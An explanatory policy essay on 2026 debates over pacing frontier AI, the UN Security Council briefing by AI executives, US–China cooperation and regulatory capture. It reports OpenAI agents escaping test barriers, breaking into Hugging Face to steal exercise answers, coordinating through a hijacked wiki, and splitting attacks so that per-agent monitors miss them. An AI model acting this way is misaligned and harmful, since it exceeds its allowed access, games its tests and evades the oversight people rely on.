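Amodei's two aims for China conflict. He wants the Chinese government to cooperate on safety and let others verify its compliance, but he also wants to deny Chinese companies the chips they need to catch up. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's reply as a response to the proposed restrictions, so it may be weak evidence of China's views on pacing AI development. Singer thought China's position might well change once its companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

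Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. On this view, export controls are useful partly because the United States can offer to relax them. Amodei wants to keep the controls during the talks, which gives China less to gain from an agreement.

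### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Altman replied to the essay the day it appeared. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. He did not address joint limits or coordination with China. Altman also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards.

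Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. He endorsed Amodei's concern but did not commit xAI to any action.

Demis Hassabis joined the discussion too, according to Shultz. Hassabis's July plan also allowed for a coordinated slowdown, but it put outside checks just before launch rather than inside the companies.

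Of the three, only Altman made a promise that outsiders could check. That promise fits what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that competitors almost always became more interested in the practice afterward.

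One quick promise is weak evidence for this, particularly since Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Mowshowitz also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic can best lead others towards better practices when it has the best models, but its efforts to stay ahead push its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

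### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei was again concentrating on national law. In Part 2 he outlined US legislation on frontier AI with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Anthropic has long supported these for models that companies release commercially.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Amodei had already asked for mandatory outside tests in June.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** A statute would turn the voluntary promises of September into a duty for every frontier developer.
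4. **Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** These would apply to AI's role in building more capable AI.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also govern how fast the most advanced models improve.

The word "full" in the fourth principle matters because most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last human tasks. If a research project takes people 100 days and AI can do its share almost instantly, the project takes 50 days when AI does half of the work, 10 days when it does 90%, and one day when it does 99%. Actual progress would speed up less than this, because experiments also need chips and time. But the example shows why a legislator might allow AI to do much of the research and still insist on keeping people in the process.

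Such a limit would be difficult to write, because a company could keep a person in every project and give them nothing to do except approve the AI's work. Inspectors would need to see whether that person ever rejected anything, which evaluators embedded in the company could do.

Amodei also wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. That was firmer than Anthropic's position in June, when the company was willing to let a strong enough federal law replace state rules on the safety matters it covered. States would still have been free to regulate other subjects, such as child safety. Amodei added that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

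By November, without waiting for Congress to pass a law, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a practice that a voluntary White House accord had meanwhile recommended to the whole industry. Amodei described this and several other measures as first steps towards following the five principles, and hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic can drop the measures at any time until he does so or Congress passes a law.

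International coordination was still part of the plan in November. Amodei restated the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents. But according to Mowshowitz, the specific measures he asked for on China were the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all before the US Congress. Legislators would therefore find much more in Part 2 to act on than diplomats would.

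IFP gives diplomats a more specific proposal, recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both tasks. China would not have to accept a limit immediately, and both governments would get a better idea of whether they could verify compliance with one.

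Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In early December he said that he would support a pause in frontier development, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He still warned against the United States delaying alone. The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is currently out of reach. Singer said in September that the science of verification was still at an early stage and that it was not yet clear what was technically possible, which supports that view.

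## AI executives at the UN Security Council, September 2026

Amodei presented part of his argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, eleven days after publishing his essay on pacing. France, which held the Council's monthly rotating presidency, convened the meeting while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Altman attended in person. Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke by video. The fourth speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

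### Why France called the meeting

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At a debate in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and worried especially about its military misuse, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

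Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, later explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). One was the attack on Hugging Face that had also alarmed Amodei. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions, or one every 25 seconds on average. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

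Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew of every incident. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed another one, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

### What each speaker asked for

Bengio published the text of his address as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list of the three executives' requests.

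| Speaker | Requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy; compulsory liability insurance; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; international agreements to guarantee AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast and accurate reporting and classification of incidents; secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats |
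| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments; common tests for loss of control and misuse; notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; compulsory sharing of full agent traces; more use of open-source AI |

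Bengio made the most demanding proposal, based on the licensing of medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells or operates anything. A licence to train would be especially hard to administer, because the examiners would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. They could assess the developer's security and smaller models trained in the same way, but a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lack.

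Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk. If an insurer thought a developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage, it would have to charge at least $300 million a year to break even. A developer that halved the risk could expect to pay about half as much. But the insurer would also have to be able to pay out $300 billion, which is probably beyond any private company. Many countries have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping what the operator must pay, and some use public money to cover part of the damage above the cap.

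Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. He thought the companies could slow down if they chose, but that governments shouldn't count on it. Altman agreed that companies could slow down, saying that OpenAI had done so on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models since their calls to pace the frontier. A company can release models while pacing itself, but outsiders could not tell whether either company was moving more slowly than it otherwise would have.

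According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), Altman said that a 10%, 1% or even 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and that developers should not train a model without a very strong case that people can control it. An international standard would need to set an acceptable level of risk and a method for showing that a model meets it. For aircraft, regulators accept a chance of catastrophic system failure of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of the parts. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control of a superintelligence, so a figure such as 1% is a personal judgement.

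Amodei's proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons is the easiest request to grant, partly because much of it is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. The Security Council's Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all states to outlaw the manufacture of these weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. A new agreement would add more if it covered AI models, for example by requiring developers to test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. The convention has never had an inspection system, so the verification methods Amodei requested would fill a larger gap than another ban.

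Delangue spoke as the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. He wanted companies to share agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, such as the commands it ran and the replies it received. A victim can use the traces to work out what the agents were after, and other companies can use them to search their own systems for signs of the same attack. But traces could also show criminals how a break-in worked or expose private data, so a law on sharing them would need to specify what companies may remove and how long they may wait before sharing.

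Delangue worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution. Attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries might have far better systems than everyone else. He hoped open-source tools would spread AI more evenly, and he warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery. His proposal is difficult to combine with Bengio's licences, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Bengio also wanted the companies that host frontier systems to prove that these are not dangerous. That requirement might well apply to Delangue's own company, Hugging Face, since hosting other people's models is a large part of what it does.

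All four wanted better incident reporting, but they wanted different systems. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital's network and leaves without doing damage. Bengio wanted developers to report all security incidents, which would include this one. Amodei's notification system might not cover it, because the event may be too small to matter for global security. Altman wanted the details shared through secure channels with governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Delangue wanted the global community to learn from the full trace. Incident reporting was the request closest to being met, since the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week.

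### How governments answered

The day before, on 22 September, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said that the country was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This position rules out an international licensing body or inspectorate but leaves room for secure channels and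 incident reports, which two governments can arrange without a new institution.

China's position is harder to classify. Much of what Ambassador Fu Cong told the Council was about access to the technology, though The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised China's position as a call for shared global governance. Fu wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology, criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. Free choice is compatible with common safety rules, just as airlines can choose among aircraft that have all passed safety certification. But Fu's points on free choice and open models would not limit how capable a model may become, and releasing open models widely would make such a limit harder to enforce.

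Russia's deputy representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He added that any dialogue must take place between governments and be based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any one participant can block an agreement.

Britain and France, the other two permanent members of the Council, wanted common rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20, a forum of major economies, includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so Miliband will need their agreement there too. Its declarations are not legally binding, so a government that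 opposes binding rules may find them easier to accept.

Barrot wanted governments to write the rules within the UN. He compared AI to the atom at the dawn of the nuclear age, which he said the international community had regulated in order to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". The first attempt to regulate it failed. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the international control of atomic energy. The United States, which had the lead in nuclear technology, then proposed a powerful international authority, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union, which was still working on its own bomb, wanted a ban on existing weapons first, and the commission never produced an agreement. The IAEA was not founded until 1957 and had much weaker powers than the United States had proposed. In 2026 the United States again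 had the lead, this time in AI, but it refused international control.

Many other governments were worried too. Heads of state had issued a call on AI two days before the meeting, and Liberia's ambassador warned the Council that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe. In the General Assembly's main debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with only five speakers four years earlier.

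### What the Council could do in law

The four speakers gave a briefing, which has no legal effect. The United States could not have blocked the meeting on its own, because votes on whether to hold a meeting are procedural and cannot be vetoed.

The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which that month's president reads out on behalf of all fifteen members. Every member must agree to the wording, so even an elected member such as Liberia can block it. Like a declaration, a presidential statement carries political weight but is not normally binding. Members can also make statements solely on their own behalf. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes one such joint statement on AI, made by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025.

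The Council's strongest instrument is a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions and similar measures under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, without any need for ratification. A resolution could therefore bind all 193 members on the day of the vote, while a treaty binds only the states that join it.

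The Council has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a threat. In 2014 it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa threatened international peace and security. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to knowledge useful for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes the application of Article 39 to AI as underdeveloped. The Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. An AI agent that attacks a foreign company against its developer's wishes does not fit this design well.

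The Council could avoid this difficulty as it did in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce certain laws and names no culprit. A similar resolution on AI could require states to make developers report serious incidents or test whether their models can help people develop biological weapons.

Such a resolution needs at least nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining is not a veto. If the United States voted against the resolution, it would fail even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

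Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because all five permanent members wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and it did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. A resolution against AI-built biological weapons might pass for the same reason. A limit on frontier training, however, would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto it. The United States almost certainly would, given what Trump and Kratsios said in September.

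*Aware but Unwired* suggests that Council debates could still slowly affect the law. If states keep repeating a principle such as "meaningful human control", that repetition may contribute to customary international law. But a custom needs consistent practice and a general belief among states that the law requires it. A debate in which a permanent member rejects global governance is evidence that states do not yet share that belief.

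The Council does not appear to have adopted any text on frontier AI safety between the meeting and early December. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) and the other news reports describe speeches but no resolution or presidential statement. On 30 October, Barrot called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that he said would take time but was irreversible.

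### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN also has two AI bodies that do not depend on the Security Council. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto, created both in August 2025. Neither can impose rules on states or companies, and both cover only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individual experts rather than as government representatives. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel's reports, like those of the climate body Hassabis had wanted to copy, should inform policy without recommending particular policies. Bengio's calls for licences and compulsory insurance went beyond that role, so they are best read as his own views.

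The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and others discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly scheduled one session for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants do not negotiate binding rules. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, praised both bodies in 2025 as platforms for building consensus (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Governments would still have to turn any consensus the participants reach into an agreement elsewhere.

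As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published a brief on the risk that AI agents act against their makers' intentions. The brief described how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Such coordination is worrying because a monitor that examines each agent separately could miss an attack divided among them. For example, one agent might collect passwords while a second checks which work and a third copies files, and each may look harmless on its own.

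The brief gave governments an account of the incident from experts outside OpenAI. But the panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand its records, so it depends on what companies and their victims choose to disclose. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman had promised earlier that month would be able to see much more, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had committed to letting them report to the UN.

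## The arguments for cooperation between states, and the objections

Altman and Amodei have asked governments for different things at different times, but most of their appeals make the same argument. An AI system that escapes control in one country can do harm in others. A company that slows down to prevent this falls behind companies that don't. No company can require its competitors to slow down, and competition law restricts what companies may agree among themselves. Governments therefore have to set the limits, and they have to do it together because the leading developers are in more than one country. Critics dispute every step of this argument, and many also doubt that the companies are sincere.

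### Harm that crosses borders

The best evidence for the first step is what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how they broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a parks app run by the Australian state of New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

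However, all of these incidents began at one American company, so one national law might have prevented them. A US rule on how developers must isolate their tests would have protected the German wiki as well as any treaty could. But a US law is enough only while the United States is willing to regulate and has nearly all the dangerous models. Australians can't vote for the members of Congress who would decide whether to regulate, and Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. The harm to other countries is therefore a good reason for cooperation among the few states that have frontier developers, but a weaker one for a treaty that every state must join.

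Others reply that the harm so far has been minor. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, President Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. The executives are forecasting that more capable agents will do the same things on a much larger scale. If they are right, governments that wait for proof will start negotiating only after a disaster. Garekar thought that significant safety legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely before a major incident.

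### The cost of slowing down alone

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time. But competition has driven much of their progress, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were working towards selling shares to the public. A company that fell behind could lose customers, researchers and investors.

Anthropic's early history offers some evidence of the cost. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei said the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", but it did not ruin the company. By September 2026, Karpf was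 describing Anthropic as winning the AI race.

Rushing can also slow a developer down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier developer might have progressed just as quickly. A company can avoid such setbacks without a treaty. But once a developer has fixed its leaky tests, waiting another year for alignment research saves it no time and puts it at a disadvantage to competitors.

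David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied to the executives that they are free to slow down now. Legally he is right, since no law requires anyone to train a larger model. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But a company that slows down can't make its competitors do the same. Sacks's reply is stronger as a point about credibility, because a company that gives up some revenue before asking for a law is easier to believe.

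Customers could in principle reward caution. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by whether they are on time and avoid crashes. But regulators can ground an unsafe plane, and passengers can see a crash, whereas an AI company's customers may never learn of an incident during testing.

### What competition law allows

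Under American competition (antitrust) law, a concern for safety does not automatically excuse an agreement that restricts competition. An engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether competing laboratories could break the law by slowing down together (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). A week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of having already coordinated a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is only an allegation, and public calls by several executives to slow AI down are not in themselves an agreement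 to do so.

In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to exempt AI laboratories from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. An exemption for threat information would let one company warn another about an escaped agent, but it would not obviously let them agree to train smaller models.

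Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Some caution is warranted, because competitors who meet to discuss the speed of development could also discuss prices. But the objection does not apply to limits set by a government. A company that obeys a statute is not colluding, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for one. The legal obstacle therefore mostly affects private agreements, which is a reason to prefer public rules.

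### Why two states might both race

Governments face the same temptation as companies. In June, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Trump justified his refusal to slow down by saying that whoever wins the AI race wins, according to a Chinese account of a Guardian article (凤凰网, 2026, *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰*).

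A simple game shows when two such states could keep an agreement. Each state chooses either racing or restraint, which means keeping to an agreed limit on frontier training. The numbers in each cell are invented, and they give the value of the outcome first to state A and then to state B.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

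Without inspections, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections change the result. If A cheats and B finds out, B drops its own restraint, and A gets only 1. If B doesn't find out, A gets 4. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

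4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to A, so A does better by complying when *p*, the chance of detection, is greater than one third. Cheating is worth 3.4 if that chance is 20%, so A cheats, but only 2.5 if it is 50%, so A complies.

The inspectors therefore don't need to find every hidden project, which partly answers the objection that nobody could verify an AI agreement well enough. But if A's secret project produces a superintelligence before B notices, A may keep its 4 anyway. Recursive self-improvement would make this more likely by shortening the time between a suspicious training run and a decisive advantage.

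False alarms also make the inspectors' task harder. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and the agreement collapses as a result, the expected payoff from restraint is only 2.8. The chance of catching a real cheat must then exceed 40% to deter cheating.

The parties can also make cheating less attractive. Trade sanctions, which Salib wants the United States to threaten, would lower the payoff for a state that was caught. If sanctions cut that payoff from 1 to −2, a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. Amodei suggests asking states to give up less. He told governments that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. If the gain from cheating is small,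 so that secret racing is worth 3.3 instead of 4, a 13% chance of detection is enough even without sanctions.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because a slightly better AI model, unlike extra missiles, can help to build its successor. A small advantage from cheating might therefore grow. A speed limit on self-improvement is meant to prevent this, but it has to be low enough.

All of these figures are for a state that most wants to win. A government might instead believe that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape everyone's control, including the winner's. If it values a secret victory at 2 instead of 4, cheating is worth 2 − *p*, which is less than 3 even if nobody is watching. Such a state would keep the agreement without inspectors as long as it trusted the other side. It would still want inspectors in the other country, because it gets 0 if it holds back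 while the other state races. Its best choice is to do whatever the other state does, so the two could both hold back or, through mistrust alone, end up in a race that neither wanted.

If victory is worth 4 to a state that keeps control of its AI and −6 to one that loses control, a 10% chance of losing control reduces the value of racing to 3. That is the same as the value of shared restraint, so the state would prefer restraint at any higher risk. If losing control is worth −96 instead, the threshold falls to 1%. Disagreements about cooperation are therefore often about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Altman told the Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was too high, while the US government has mostly acted as if losing to China were the greater danger.

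Both governments' preferences can change. In October, Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the assumption that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down, calling it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*). There is little evidence on this, because the United States has never slowed down.

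### How far a lead can stretch

Amodei does not want to depend on China's restraint, so he would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, he imagined that democracies were two years ahead and used six months of that lead to make their systems safe. He said there would be "no options" if the two sides were evenly matched.

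In September 2026 he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Current estimates of the lead are much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

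A three-month lead covers a quarter of one year or an eighth of two, and even the longer estimate covers only just over half of one year. These figures assume that American companies use up their whole lead, which would put them level with China, a situation that Amodei said would leave no options. If they used only a quarter of it, as in his example, they would gain about three weeks on the shorter estimate and seven weeks on the longer one.

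Both estimates compare models that anyone can download with closed ones, so neither directly measures the gap between the United States and China. The best Chinese model may be closed or unreleased, and American companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than the public one. When a company holds back a finished model for safety reasons, its measured lead shrinks even though the model is just as capable. Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of models trained for the tests, and a cybersecurity score is weak evidence of, for instance, how well a model can do AI research.

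It is also unclear what counts as a lead. Bauschard points out that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. On this view, what matters is whether either side can use AI against the other in a way the other can't counter. A lead can also disappear quickly. In July, Chinese developer Moonshot AI was catching up fast with its Kimi K3 model (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*), and a thief who copied an American model's weights could close most of the gap overnight.

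Still, a plan that depends on the current lead alone could work only if the estimates were badly wrong. A one-year slowdown would need a lead about four times as long as Raschka's figure or nearly twice as long as Epoch AI's. In its paper on competition with China in 2028, Anthropic admits that Chinese developers trail closely. It argues that stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Amodei's plan requires. But the paper is about a lead in 2028, and Amodei fears a disaster before then.

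Parrack thinks the United States can afford to slow down anyway, because its real advantage is computing power. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, since some experiments must wait for the results of others, so he suggests that the American laboratory might work about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its compute advantage. On these figures, if it moved half its research compute to safety, it would still work about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory, and its lead would grow.

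This is a good reply to Amodei's limit, which matters most if both sides are already moving at the same speed. But if American laboratories could work nearly twice as fast, their measured lead should be growing steadily, and Kimi K3 is some evidence that it is not. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by learning from American models. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, or if export controls failed. In either case, an American laboratory would have less of an advantage to give up.

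In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so no realistic lead would be long enough and the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

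A very long lead would also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, a lead that gives American companies time for safety work could also give China a reason to attack. This is an argument for reaching an agreement while neither side is far ahead.

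### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Critics argued that the September appeals were designed partly to protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors. Mills names Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, among the critics.

Rules can have this effect even when the people who write them mean well. If testing and audits cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 20% and may have to give up.

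Anthropic has answered this charge by pointing to SB 53, the California law it supported, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue, which it could probably bear. The exemption is therefore a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to challenge Anthropic.

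A limit on the pace of development could also protect the leaders. If every company had to improve its models at half its former speed, the order would stay the same and nobody could overtake Anthropic. With a fixed ceiling on abilities, the leader would have to wait there while the others caught up. The kind of limit a company supports is therefore some evidence of its motives. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are closer to a ceiling, at least until a developer can prove that its safeguards are good enough to exceed one.

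Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. For example, requiring every developer to carry out tests that Anthropic already carries out would cost its competitors more. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would remain independent without the threat of government fines behind them. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If AI companies pay them as much as engineers, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the company's fraud came to light.

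This is a serious objection to the voluntary scheme. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing in June and wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. A statute could also solve the pay problem by funding the evaluators through a levy, which is how many countries fund financial regulators.

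An argument for regulation can be correct even when the company making it would benefit. Anthropic would gain from some of the rules it wants, but Yoshua Bengio, who does not run a frontier AI company, asked the Security Council for much stricter ones. The risk that companies will shape regulation to suit themselves is a good reason for outsiders to write the details of a law, but it is not evidence against the danger.

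### How the companies behaved

OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably already trained the models they released in the days after Amodei's essay, but holding one back would have been an easy way to show they were serious. At the end of September, OpenAI did cancel one release over safety concerns. It also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, whereas Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

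In 2023, Anthropic introduced a responsible scaling policy that required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. Other companies adopted similar policies within months, and Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well". But in February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, saying that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

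The change supports the executives' claim that companies can't be relied on to hold back alone, since even one that had built its reputation on safety gave up the promise when competition became intense. It also makes Anthropic's newer voluntary promises less reassuring, because the company could drop its embedded evaluators for the same reason.

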